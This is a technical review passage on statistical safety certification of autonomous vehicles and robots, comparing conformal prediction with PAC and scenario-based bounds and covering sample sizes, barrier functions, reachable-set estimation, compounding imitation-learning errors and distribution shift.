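If engineers use the largest score as the margin, one unusually large error can make it very cautious. They can ignore a few of the most extreme scores instead, but they have to choose how many to ignore before they see the scores. They also need as many encounters as a held-out test that allows the same number of failures.

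### Do PAC guarantees need far more data?

According to Sun's survey, as ε shrinks, a conformal guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε samples and a PAC guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε². At ε = 0.001, the PAC guarantee would need a thousand times as many samples as the conformal one.

The formula above does not support such a gap, because both requirements are of order 1/ε. Lowering ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the conformal requirement from 999 to 9,999 and the PAC requirement from 13,809 to 138,149, about tenfold in each case. The PAC requirement is larger by a factor of about ln(1/δ), which is 13.8 for δ = 10⁻⁶, because it provides a guarantee for one particular calibration set.

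Engineers need on the order of 1/ε² samples if they use Hoeffding's inequality, or if they want to estimate an arbitrary failure rate, which may be near one half, to within ε. Neither is necessary for showing that a miss rate is small. Sun is right that the average guarantee needs weaker assumptions and less data, and that the PAC guarantee is stronger.

### Adaptive cruise control

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) compares the two guarantees in simulation. A car follows another that brakes unpredictably. A safety filter, which overrides the cruise controller when necessary, limits the following car's acceleration. The limit depends on how hard the lead car might brake in the next hundredth of a second, and the filter estimates this from 10,000 recorded accelerations.

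The requirement was that the car should stay within its safety limits for the next ten time steps with probability at least 80%, and that this should be true for at least 85% of calibration sets. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps, each with a new calibration set, and checked how many trials met the 80% target:

| Calibration | Braking allowed for, on average | Trials that met the target |
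|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 1.56 m/s² | 52.23% |
| PAC guarantee | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| Known worst case | 8 m/s² | not tested |

Under the Beta distribution, about 53% of calibration sets should produce a margin that meets the target for a single step with these settings, which is close to the result for the average guarantee. An engineer who calibrated once and relied on that guarantee would have had little better than an even chance of meeting the requirement.

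The PAC version was more cautious than necessary because Lee and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality. It leaves only 74 of the 10,000 scores above the margin, while the binomial sum would allow about 188 at the same confidence. With the binomial sum, the filter would allow for braking of about 1.64 m/s². So most of the extra caution came from the inequality, and very little from the PAC guarantee itself. As with held-out tests, Hoeffding's inequality would add far more unnecessary caution at stricter targets.

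The experiment provides little evidence about crashes. Its safety limit combined the gap and the difference in speed, so driving 19.9 metres behind another car at the same speed counted as a breach. The simulation also drew a new acceleration for the lead car every hundredth of a second, whereas a real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking for a second or more. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover this kind of dependence between successive accelerations.

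### Planning around calibrated errors

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin with a much less predictable component, a model that interprets images and text. In its simulations, a four-legged robot walks towards hazards that have not happened yet, such as a loose ceiling fixture about to fall. The model predicts how the objects will move, and the planner treats each predicted position, plus the margin around it, as occupied, so the robot brakes while it still has room to stop.

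The margin came from 1,000 calibration trajectories with ε = 0.05. Each trajectory's score was its largest scaled prediction error over all the objects and times that the planner would use. The guarantee limits the miss rate to 5% on average over possible calibration sets. For the set that was drawn, the binomial sum gives a miss rate of at most about 6.7% at 99% confidence.

The robot avoided collisions in 149 of 150 episodes (99.3%) with the margin and in 148 (98.7%) without it. With a filter that considered only the current positions of objects, it avoided them in 43.3%. Episodes in which the robot stopped short of the goal counted as safe. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from predicting the objects' motion, and a difference of one episode is too small to show whether the margin helped.

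Even when the margin holds, the robot is safe only if it has a manoeuvre that avoids the enlarged region. Kim and colleagues handle this separately by checking at each step that the robot could still brake to a safe stop. They also assume that the objects' motion does not depend on the robot's actions, which would be false if, for example, a cyclist swerved because the car had moved closer.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, calibrated a margin for errors in a vehicle's estimate of its own state. The simulated vehicle measures its position with some noise and must estimate its velocity. They scored each of 500 calibration runs by its largest estimation error and took the 476th smallest score, 0.0742, as the margin for ε = 0.05. The controller then treats obstacles of radius 2 as slightly larger.

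The theorem guarantees that the true state stays clear of the obstacles for the whole five-second run with probability at least 95%, provided the known limits on the growth of errors between measurements are correct. The 95% is again an average over calibration sets. For the 500 runs drawn, the miss rate is at most about 7.5%, with 99% confidence. The engineers also need to know the true state during calibration, which on a real vehicle would require extra sensors or a motion-tracking system.

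Calibration data can depend on the margin. A larger margin makes the controller steer differently, which can change the estimation errors and require a new margin. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. In their example, the margin did not affect the errors, because the control input affects the true and estimated states equally and cancels out of the error.

### The dispute over pass-fail scores

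Some researchers have also used conformal prediction to certify complete systems, scoring each run as a pass or a fail instead of by a distance. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, studied a neural network that estimates which states allow three simulated cars to avoid colliding. They sampled states that the network marked as safe, simulated a run from each under the learned controller, and counted the collisions. Accepting some collisions in the sample let them raise the volume of the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed share of safe states fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

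Coppola and Mazo object to the conformal derivation of such results. If each run scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it is safe, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible scores for the next run. The set is either {0}, which predicts a safe run, or {0, 1}, which rules out neither outcome. Vovk's theorem limits how often the next score falls outside this set. They argue that this is different from limiting how often the system fails.

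Their example has two calibration runs and an error level at which the output is {0} unless both runs fail. For a claimed limit E on the failure probability, the theorem gives a confidence of E², which is 81% when E = 0.9. If the true failure probability is 0.95, both runs fail about 90% of the time, and the output is {0, 1}, which is always right. In the other 10% of cases the output is {0}, which is right only 5% of the time, although the claim requires at least 10%. The theorem still holds, since 90% is more than 81%, but only because the output is so often {0, 1}, which rules out neither outcome. An engineer in this example who sees {0} and concludes that the failure probability is at most 0.9 is always wrong.

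The theorem also requires engineers to fix the error level in advance. Coppola and Mazo point out that Lin and Bansal instead calculated it from the number of failures they observed. They make the same criticism of Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal's 2024 paper on black-box systems, which builds on Lin and Bansal's framework. They also correct a 2024 paper on robot simulations by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, who argued that conformal prediction reduces to the Clopper-Pearson interval when scores are pass or fail.

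The example is less damaging than it first appears, because any statistical test gives a false result on some unlucky samples. The test is valid if this happens no more often than the confidence level allows. Suppose an engineer fixes E and the error level beforehand, issues a certificate after {0} and refuses one after {0, 1}. With a true failure probability of 0.95, the engineer issues a false certificate 9.75% of the time, within the 19% allowed. This procedure is a held-out test with a planned number of permitted failures. Coppola and Mazo are right that it does not estimate the failure probability, but it is a valid test of whether that probability is below E.

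The certificates can also remain valid despite the criticism. Lin and Bansal derive a second bound from scenario optimisation with discarding, and its formula is the binomial sum for a held-out test with k failures. The Clopper-Pearson argument proves that bound directly, whatever k turns out to be, as long as the engineers fix the region before they draw the test states. If they test several regions and keep the best, they need a union bound. This barely weakens the guarantee here, because Lin and Bansal set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, and even a million candidate regions would leave a total δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

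### Choosing the margin after seeing the scores

Dietrich and colleagues agree with Coppola and Mazo that Lin and Bansal set the error level incorrectly, and they work out what setting it correctly requires. With N samples, k can take N + 1 values, so engineers who want to choose k after seeing the data can give each value a share δ/(N + 1) and apply the union bound.

They compared this corrected conformal bound with a held-out test on estimated reachable sets of the Duffing oscillator, at δ = 10⁻⁹. The averages over 50 repetitions were:

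| Samples | Held-out bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.0226 | 0.0280 |
| 15,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0084 |

The conformal bound is 24% higher with 1,500 samples and 15% higher with 15,000, for regions of almost the same volume. A held-out test avoids this increase because the region stays the same whatever the number of failures. In conformal prediction, each k gives a different margin with its own miss probability, so the guarantee can be wrong in more ways.

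The link with scenario optimisation follows from the same binomial sum. Suppose engineers look for the smallest margin that covers all but k of the N calibration scores. This is a scenario program with one decision variable and k discarded samples, and its solution is the (N − k)-th smallest score. That is also the conformal margin. The probability that its miss rate exceeds ε is the sum derived above, which is the condition for discarding with d = 1. The two methods therefore give the same margin and the same guarantee whenever k is the same. (Dietrich and colleagues' own proof uses a closed-form expression that implies a negative number of discarded samples, but the equivalence does not depend on it.)

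In a second comparison, with 1,047 samples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the conformal margin reduced the region's volume by 3.2, from about 19.5, and the scenario margin reduced it by 0.2. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that scenario optimisation needs fewer samples for a PAC bound, but the two margins used different values of k. The conformal margin was set for an average miss rate of 0.05 and left 51 scores outside, while the scenario margin discarded six. By the binomial sum, their PAC bounds at δ = 10⁻⁹ are about 0.10 and 0.034, respectively. For the target bound of 0.05, engineers could have discarded 15 samples under either method.

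Dietrich and colleagues recommend the held-out test when engineers are already happy with their region, as the test gives a tight bound with few assumptions. Calibration is more useful when the original region is poor, since it can enlarge or shrink the region until the miss rate is acceptable.

### Learned safety filters

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) used both a calibrated margin and a pass-fail certificate. Their simulated car has to overtake another on a road with oncoming traffic. An ordinary controller drives until a neural network predicts danger, and then a learned backup controller takes over. The network estimates how safe the car would be under the backup controller, but it can overestimate that safety. The researchers measured the overestimates on 10,000 calibration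 states and subtracted a margin from every estimate.

They trained five such networks with their own backup controllers and tested each on 50 runs with ε = 0.06. They also tested an ensemble that, at each dangerous moment, uses the backup controller with the highest corrected safety estimate:

| Controller | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller only | 46% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
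| Best single filter | 2% |
| Ensemble | 4% |

The ensemble failed in two of 50 runs and the best filter in one, a difference too small to tell which is safer. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 12% for the ensemble and 9% for the best filter. The ensemble's practical advantage is that engineers do not need to know beforehand which of the five filters is good.

The worst filter had the largest margin, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best. This margin made the backup controller take over early, often in situations that were rare in its training, and Tabbara and colleagues think this caused many of the filter's failures. The calibration states came from runs without a margin, so the guarantee did not cover the states the car reached once the margin changed its behaviour.

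They therefore add a second stage, which runs the finished system from new starting states and counts the failures. This is a sound way to certify the system, but their proof sets the conformal error level from the observed count, a step that Coppola and Mazo reject. They conclude that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution, although that probability is a fixed number for a finished controller. The lower 5% point of their Beta distribution is still usable because it equals the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound on that probability. An engineer could compute this bound from the failure count without conformal prediction.

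## From single predictions to whole trajectories

A bound on the failure probability of each decision can be useless for a whole journey. A steering controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If a guarantee limits the failure probability of each decision to 10⁻⁴, the union bound on the probability of at least one failure in that hour is 36,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

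Assuming that the hour's 36,000 decisions fail independently barely helps, since the chance of at least one failure is then 1 − 0.9999^36,000, or about 97%. But if one hour in 10,000 fails at every step and the others have no failures, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ both per decision and per hour. A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per decision is therefore compatible with any hourly failure probability from 10⁻⁴ to 1.

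The union bound falls to 0.001 per hour only if each decision has a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Verifying this at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires about 497 million independently sampled decisions without a failure.

### Errors change the states that come next

In a closed loop, a controller's errors affect the situations it meets next, so even 497 million recorded decisions might not be enough. In an invented example, a lane-keeping controller errs once in 10,000 steps near the centre of the lane but once in ten near the edge. Recordings of good human drivers show almost only centred cars, so the measured error rate is 10⁻⁴. Suppose one error takes the car to the edge and a second in a row takes it out of the lane. Using the measured rate for both errors gives a probability of leaving the lane of 10⁻⁸ per step, or about 0.04% per hour at ten steps per second. The true probability is 10⁻⁴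 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per step, or about 30% per hour.

Researchers have studied this effect most closely in imitation learning, where a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If the controller picks the wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the controller's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most the order of εH². One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the steps that remain after it, which may all go badly because the expert's recordings never covered the states the controller is now in. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and 100 steps, mistakes with no lasting effect would add at most 0.01 to the loss on average, while mistakes that spoil the rest of the run could add about 0.5.

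The 2020 paper proves that no learning algorithm can avoid the factor H² without further assumptions, even if the learner can try out actions and ask the expert what to do. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points to one way to avoid this factor when the learner knows how the system responds to its actions. If the learner's error bound held for all states simultaneously, the total error would grow only in proportion to H.

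Small errors can also grow when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) traces this to a factor in the closed-loop equations that multiplies a deviation at every step. A factor of 1.1 turns a deviation of 1 millimetre into about 14 metres after 100 steps, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it almost to zero.

### Making the whole run the trial

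The simplest remedy is to count a whole run as one trial, which fails if anything goes wrong at any step. A maker who wants ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for an hour of driving needs 13,809 one-hour runs without a failure. The runs must be independent, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The test includes all the effects of the controller's errors and needs no model of how the car moves.

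The driving takes 13,809 hours in total, or about 19 months of continuous driving. It includes about 497 million decisions, as many as the union bound required, but the maker now needs only 13,809 independent samples. A thousand simulators running in parallel in real time could finish in about 14 hours.

The guarantee covers only that controller and that hour, not the second hour of a longer drive, which begins with warmer brakes and perhaps a dirtier camera. Testing with ten-second runs is faster, since 13,809 of them take only 38 hours, but an hour contains 360 such runs, so the union bound on the probability of failure during the hour rises to 0.36. This bound holds only if the test's starting states match those at the start of each ten-second segment of the drive. It also limits only the average failure probability over starting states.

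### Barrier functions

Engineers can use a barrier function to show that a system stays safe from every starting state in a region by checking only single steps. The function h assigns a number to each state, positive inside the region they want to certify and zero or negative at every unsafe state. If no single step can take h from positive to zero or below, a system that starts in the region never leaves it. Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find such a function does not prove that the system is unsafe.

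For example, suppose that at each step a lane-keeping controller removes a fifth of the car's distance x from the lane centre, and then a gust moves the car sideways by d metres. The next position is 0.8x + d, and the car is safe within 1 metre of the centre. Take h(x) = 1 − |x|. If no gust moves the car by more than 0.2 metres, then

h(next) = 1 − |0.8x + d| ≥ 1 − 0.8|x| − 0.2 = 0.8 h(x)

so h stays positive from every safe starting position with |x| < 1.

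Now suppose that stronger gusts are possible but rare. Engineers can bound their probability by recording gusts and counting how many exceed 0.2 metres, without knowing the distribution. If none of 13,809 independent gusts does, the probability of a stronger one is at most 0.001, with confidence 1 − δ for δ = 10⁻⁶. A gust of 0.2 metres or less satisfies the condition at every position in the lane, so the same bound applies wherever the car is.

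Most systems have no such obvious barrier function, so engineers fit one to the sampled disturbances. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that the engineers know exactly how a state and a disturbance produce the next state, but not how likely each disturbance is. Their main method has four steps:

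1. Write h as a polynomial with m adjustable coefficients.
2. Draw N disturbances independently.
3. Require h to be zero or negative at every unsafe state that the system could reach in one step. Also require h(next) ≥ γh(now) for every safe state under each of the N disturbances, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
4. Among the polynomials that meet these conditions, choose the one with the highest average over the safe states, which tends to make the certified region large.

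If the dynamics are also polynomial, standard software can solve this problem. If no useful polynomial meets the conditions, the region is empty and the method produces no certificate.

### A guarantee for one state or for all of them

Wu and colleagues derive two sample sizes for this method. The first uses the VC dimension, which is at most m here, and the second uses scenario theory. For a polynomial with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formulas give:

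| Theory | Samples required | Result | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + m ln(40/ε)) | 66,353 | One step from one state, fixed in advance |
| Scenario | (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) | 4,382 | Any number of steps from every state in the region |

The VC guarantee takes 15 times as many samples and covers much less. Its confidence level applies to each state separately, and a sample that is representative for one state can be misleading for another. For 1,000 states at δ = 0.001 each, the union bound on the probability that at least one bound is false is 1. A trajectory can pass through any of infinitely many states, so the engineers cannot combine these one-step bounds into a guarantee for the whole trajectory.

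The scenario guarantee avoids this by counting a disturbance as a failure if it breaks the condition at any safe state. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of new disturbances are failures. Every state in the region therefore has a probability of at least 1 − ε of staying in it for one more step, and at least (1 − ε)ᵏ of staying for k steps. This approach requires h to be linear in its coefficients, which allows polynomials but excludes neural networks. The VC argument also works for other kinds of function with a finite VC dimension.

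In one simulated example with two state variables, the scenario method with ε = 0.01 certified 64.5% of the safe set. With 99.9% confidence, every state in that region has a probability of at least 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, of staying safe for five steps. A method that allows for every possible disturbance certified 45.4%, and it needed a polynomial of degree eight to do so. It certified nothing with degree four, which was enough for the scenario method.

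The finite-time bound still decays quickly. At ε = 0.01, it falls below one half after 69 steps, or about seven seconds at ten steps a second. To guarantee safety for an hour with a failure probability of 0.001 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula would require about two billion sampled disturbances.

The scenario method can also certify nothing when large disturbances are common, as happened in a model of a jet engine even at ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a *stochastic* barrier function, which only has to satisfy its condition on average over the disturbances. It produced a useful one-step bound for many states of the engine, only about 0.01 worse than the bound calculated from the true distribution. But this guarantee again holds for one state at a time, and with the settings used for the engine, its formula gives a sample size of more than 120 million disturbances.

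### Safety without a time limit

A guarantee can last indefinitely if the system reaches a *robust invariant set*, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can push it out of. In the lane example, the whole lane is such a set if no gust can move the car by more than 0.2 metres.

If gusts can move the car by up to 0.4 metres, the lane contains no such set, and the car will eventually leave the lane, however rare strong gusts are. Six consecutive gusts of almost 0.4 metres to the right would push the car out from any position. The chance of this happening in the next six steps may be tiny, but it is not zero, so over unlimited time it is certain to happen.

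Wu, Ong and Xue prove the general result in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. A system has a positive probability of staying safe for ever from at least one state if, and only if, its safe set contains a robust invariant set. Their method follows from this:

1. Compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of possible disturbances. This step needs no disturbance samples.
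2. Use sampled disturbances to fit a second function, which must grow by at least a fixed factor at every step until the system enters the invariant set. The function has a maximum, so it can grow for only a limited number of steps, K.
3. Apply scenario theory. With confidence 1 − δ, the growth condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so the system reaches the invariant set safely with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ.

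After that, the system stays safe for ever. The failure probability therefore accumulates only over the K steps before it reaches the set.

The theorem assumes known, continuous dynamics. It also assumes that disturbances are independent from one step to the next and come from a known *compact* range (closed, with finite limits). Their distribution must have *full support*, meaning that disturbances near every point of the range have positive probability. If the engineers set the range too wide, the certificate is still valid, but they may find a smaller invariant set or none. If they set it too narrow, the guarantee of permanent safety fails, because a disturbance outside the range could push the system out of the supposedly invariant set.

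In the main example, the state is a point in a disc of radius 1, and a typical step halves its distance from the centre. The disturbance ranges from −1 to 1 but is nearly always close to zero. The largest possible disturbance would push any point more than 0.316 from the centre further outwards, so the robust invariant set covers only 10% of the disc. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001, the method certified 86.9% of the disc, using 1,528 sampled disturbances for the guarantee and another 1,528 to set up the calculation.

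Much of that region has a weak guarantee, because states further from the invariant set need more steps to reach it. At K = 15, the guaranteed probability of permanent safety is 0.63. Over three repetitions with different random samples, an average of 42.8% of the disc had a guarantee of at least 0.8. One state at a distance of 0.45 from the centre had K = 2 and a bound of 0.97² = 0.9409. Its true probability of permanent safety is far closer to 1, because only a disturbance more than 11 standard deviations from the mean could move it outwards.

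More samples would tighten the bound. Bounding the failure probability from that state at 0.001 with δ = 10⁻⁶ requires ε = 0.0005 at each step, and the formula gives about 119,000 disturbances if K is still 2. Recording that many at ten a second would take 3.3 hours, compared with 13,809 hours for the whole-run test. The shorter recording time depends on strong assumptions about the dynamics and disturbances. Real gusts often last several seconds, so disturbances recorded a tenth of a second apart are not independent. The experiments used only polynomial systems with up to six state variables, and none included a neural network.

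### Estimating reachable sets from samples

When engineers cannot find a barrier function, they can estimate where the system may go by running it from many random starting states. As with the Duffing oscillator, they draw a region around the end points and bound the probability that a new run ends outside it. If the region contains no obstacle, this also bounds the probability of hitting one at the end of the run. To cover every time step without returning to the union bound, engineers can draw a region for each step and count a run as a miss if it is outside the region for any step.

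Such a region can meet its probability target and still have the wrong shape. Suppose one run in 2,000 swerves far to the left. A region that leaves out all of these runs still meets a target of ε = 0.001, but it does not show that the car could reach the left-hand pavement. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety-critical uses also need geometric accuracy. It examines how many runs are needed for every reachable state to lie within a distance r of the estimated region, and for the region to extend no further than r beyond the true reachable set.

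The number of starting points needed depends on how fast nearby trajectories can separate. After time T, two trajectories can be up to e^(LT) times as far apart as they were at the start, where L is a constant that limits how sharply the dynamics vary from one state to the next. To ensure that no gap is larger than r at time T, neighboring starting points must be within about r/e^(LT) of each other. Covering a starting set of radius R in n dimensions at that spacing takes roughly (Re^(LT)/r)ⁿ points.

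Liu and colleagues prove that this number of runs is enough, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, if the starting set has no thin spikes and the sampling neglects no part of it. They also prove that no estimator based only on independently sampled end points can do much better in the worst case. With r equal to a tenth of R, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, their lower bound gives:

| State variables | Runs needed in the worst case, at least |
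|---|---|
| 2 | 213 |
| 4 | 39,000 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
| 12 | 46 trillion |

Fully describing one drone's position, orientation and motion takes twelve state variables. With six variables, doubling the time multiplies the number by about 400.

The team simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints (four, six and eight state variables) and measured how the error shrank as the number of runs grew. At the published rates, halving the error would take about 12, 27 and 65 times as many runs, respectively. When the team searched for starting states that would reveal new parts of the set, the factors were about 7, 13 and 23. The lower bound does not apply to this targeted sampling, but more state variables still made the problem much harder.

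A PAC guarantee does not need this geometric accuracy if starting states in deployment follow the sampled distribution. A held-out test needs only 13,809 runs for any number of state variables, because it only has to show that at most 0.1% of runs end outside the region. The shape matters when a planner treats the region as complete, or when someone can choose the starting state.

### Which component errors matter

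A safety argument for a whole system can also start from a bound on one component, as with the margins for prediction and estimation errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the output of perception as the true quantity plus an error. Engineers can then design the controller for the true quantity and make it tolerate errors up to some bound. The safety proof uses only this bound, so it doesn't require a model of how every possible scene produces a camera image. The bound must come from data, and the paper criticises earlier work on vision-based controllers for choosing it by hand.

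The engineers first prove that a run is safe if the error stays within its limit throughout. They then use independent runs to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error exceeds the limit at some point in at most a fraction ε of runs. The probability that a run fails is therefore at most ε, with the same confidence.

The limit should depend on what the closed loop can tolerate. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, and its controller starts to brake as soon as the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 35 metres. The car covers the 10 metres between those distances in half a second, during which the controller makes about five decisions. It brakes too late only if the estimate stays above 35 metres for that whole half-second. A single large overestimate would not make it brake too late, nor would any error made when the obstacle is 200 metres away.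 Underestimates make the car brake early. If the maker counted every frame with an error above 5 metres as a failure, most of those failures might not affect whether the car stops in time.

How long an error lasts can matter more than its size. Suppose there is no wind and a lane-keeping controller corrects a fifth of the car's estimated distance from the centre at each step. If the estimate is wrong by 30 centimetres for a single step, the car moves 6 centimetres off course and is back within 1 centimetre of the centre in about a second. If the error alternates between 30 centimetres to the left and 30 to the right at each step, the car swings only about 3 centimetres to either side. If the error is always 30 centimetres to the same side, the car settles 30 centimetres off centre. A proof that uses only the maximum error has to allow for the last case, so its bound is valid for all three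 but too cautious for the first two.

When a system has several learned components, engineers must divide ε among them. If perception and prediction may each exceed their limits in at most 0.05% of runs, the union bound ensures that at least one does so in at most 0.1% of runs. Showing this with δ = 10⁻⁶ overall takes about 29,000 runs in which neither exceeds its limit, roughly twice as many as testing the finished car on whole runs. Networks such as power grids may be too big to analyse as a whole, so engineers combine certificates for their parts. Samari and colleagues explain that these methods often use *small-gain* reasoning, which checks that disturbances shrink as they pass from one part to another and back. If one part passes on at most half of a disturbance and the other multiplies it by at most 1.5, each round trip leaves at most three quarters of it.

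Engineers who certify components separately may be able to change the controller and redo only the proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) divides the system in this way. It builds a simplified model of sensing and perception from sample runs and combines it with a known control policy and known dynamics.

A new controller can take the car to states that a bound averaged over the old controller's runs does not cover. Bounds that vary with the state can help, because the proof can then use the limit that applies in each state the new controller reaches. The maker then needs enough data even from states that a good controller rarely visits, such as those near the edge of the lane.

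## When deployment differs from the data

Every bound so far assumes that the trials are drawn i.i.d. from the distribution the system will face in deployment, and the formulas give the same result even when that assumption is false.

### Video frames are not independent trials

The braking detector's test needs 13,809 encounters. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects that many frames in under eight minutes, but at four encounters an hour, the car meets on average half an obstacle in that time. If it meets one and detects it, the maker has one successful trial, and the correct bound on the miss probability at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 0.999999, instead of the 0.001 obtained by counting every frame as a trial.

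Robot datasets can be just as short. In *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) applied conformal prediction to 5,456 sensor readings from a wall-following robot, or about ten minutes of driving at nine readings a second. Error rates stayed close to the chosen limits on the test readings, a tenth of the same data. This is good evidence that the limits would hold at other moments in those ten minutes, but weak evidence that they would hold in another room.

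To choose the independent unit, engineers can list the possible causes of failure and ask how long each one lasts. Glare may last a second, fog a morning, and a badly mounted camera the life of the car. Suppose ten test cars record 1,381 encounters each without a miss. These may well count as 13,810 independent trials for failures caused by brief glare, but they count as only ten for failures caused by the camera mounting. With ten trials, up to 26% of cars could have the mounting fault at 95% confidence.

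If only whole drives are independent, the maker can either pick one encounter at random from each drive, which gives a bound for a random encounter on a random drive, or count each drive as one trial. Either way, N is the number of drives. Failures clustered in a few drives suggest dependence, but when a test has no failures, the engineers lack this evidence and have to argue from the causes. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) similarly notes that PAC-Bayes bounds are meaningful only if the process that generated the data was suitable.

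Some conformal methods work with dependent data but give weaker guarantees. Sun describes one that recalibrates on a sliding window of recent errors. Its coverage is approximate, and it requires errors far apart in time to be nearly independent. Adaptive conformal inference assumes nothing about the distribution. It widens the margin after a miss and narrows it slightly otherwise, which keeps the average miss rate near its target over a long run. But a margin that fails 5% of the time overall may still fail every time a cyclist swerves. In *CoCoNav* (2026), two planners that continually corrected their margins had a 100% success rate in crowd-navigation tests under changed conditions, but the long-run guarantee does not imply this result.

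### Failures concentrated in one condition

An overall bound can hold even when the failure rate is much higher in one condition, as with the detector that missed obstacles only at night. If a condition makes up a share s of encounters, the bound allows a failure probability of up to ε/s within it. With ε = 0.001, the detector could miss 10% of obstacles in fog if fog occurs in 1% of encounters. It could miss every overturned lorry if such lorries make up fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

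A separate bound of 0.001 for fog requires 13,809 foggy encounters without a miss. Cars driving at random would need about 1.4 million encounters to collect that many, so sending them to foggy areas is much more efficient.

If the maker wants bounds for ten conditions to hold jointly at δ = 10⁻⁶, the union bound raises the requirement to 16,111 encounters for each. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness and a wet road, have 1,024 combinations, and bounds for all of them would take about 21 million encounters in total.

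A separate bound for each condition still holds when the mix of conditions changes. If a detector misses at most 0.1% of obstacles in fog and at most 0.1% in clear weather, it misses at most 0.1% in a town with any amount of fog, provided the fog there resembles the fog in the test.

The choice of conformal score can also determine which group has most of the misses. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from a single image, and used conformal prediction to produce a sphere meant to contain the true position in 90% of cases. On images like those used for calibration, one type of network's spheres contained the true position for 92.9% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 80.9% of the farthest fifth. When Dolgov made the radius proportional to distance, coverage fell to 73.9% for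 the nearest fifth and rose to 96.4% for the farthest.

### What a shift does to the bound

The *total variation distance* η between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A missed obstacle is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most η:

failure probability in deployment ≤ ε + η

Engineers may instead know that no kind of case is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the data. Each failing case then counts at most B times as much:

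failure probability in deployment ≤ Bε

With ε = 0.001, the formulas give these bounds for some invented changes:

| Change in deployment | η | B | ε + η | Bε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog rises from 1% to 2% of encounters | 0.01 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Fog rises from 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
| Fog rises from 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.0009 | 10 | 0.0019 | 0.01 |
| A new kind of vehicle makes up 1% | 0.01 | none | 0.011 | no bound |

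The bound Bε usually works better when deployment makes a familiar condition more common, unless that condition was very rare in the data. The bound fails when deployment includes something absent from the data, because no finite B exists.

The last row also shows that a small shift can raise the bound by much more than further testing can lower it. The detector might miss all the new vehicles, which alone would make its miss rate 0.01, ten times the certified limit. If the maker tested ten times as many encounters and lowered ε to 0.0001, the bound would fall only from 0.011 to 0.0101.

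### Why η and B are rarely known

To measure a shift, engineers need data from deployment. If they have enough encounters with known outcomes, they can test the component on those instead of using the formulas. If they have only unlabelled camera images, comparing the two samples directly is useless. The samples will probably have no image in common, so the total variation distance between them will be 1 even if the underlying distribution has not changed. A sharp rise in failures can prove that η is large, but showing that η is below 0.001 is much harder.

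*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a limit on PAC guarantees under *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change in frequency but the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. The engineers have labelled data from the old conditions but only unlabelled inputs from the new ones. Without further assumptions, if a method has a PAC guarantee for every such shift, its prediction set must contain almost any given outcome with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. For the cyclist predictor with ε = δ = 0.05, the set would have to include nearly any given position, even one a kilometre away, at least 90% of the time. The paper therefore gives a guarantee that holds only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows.

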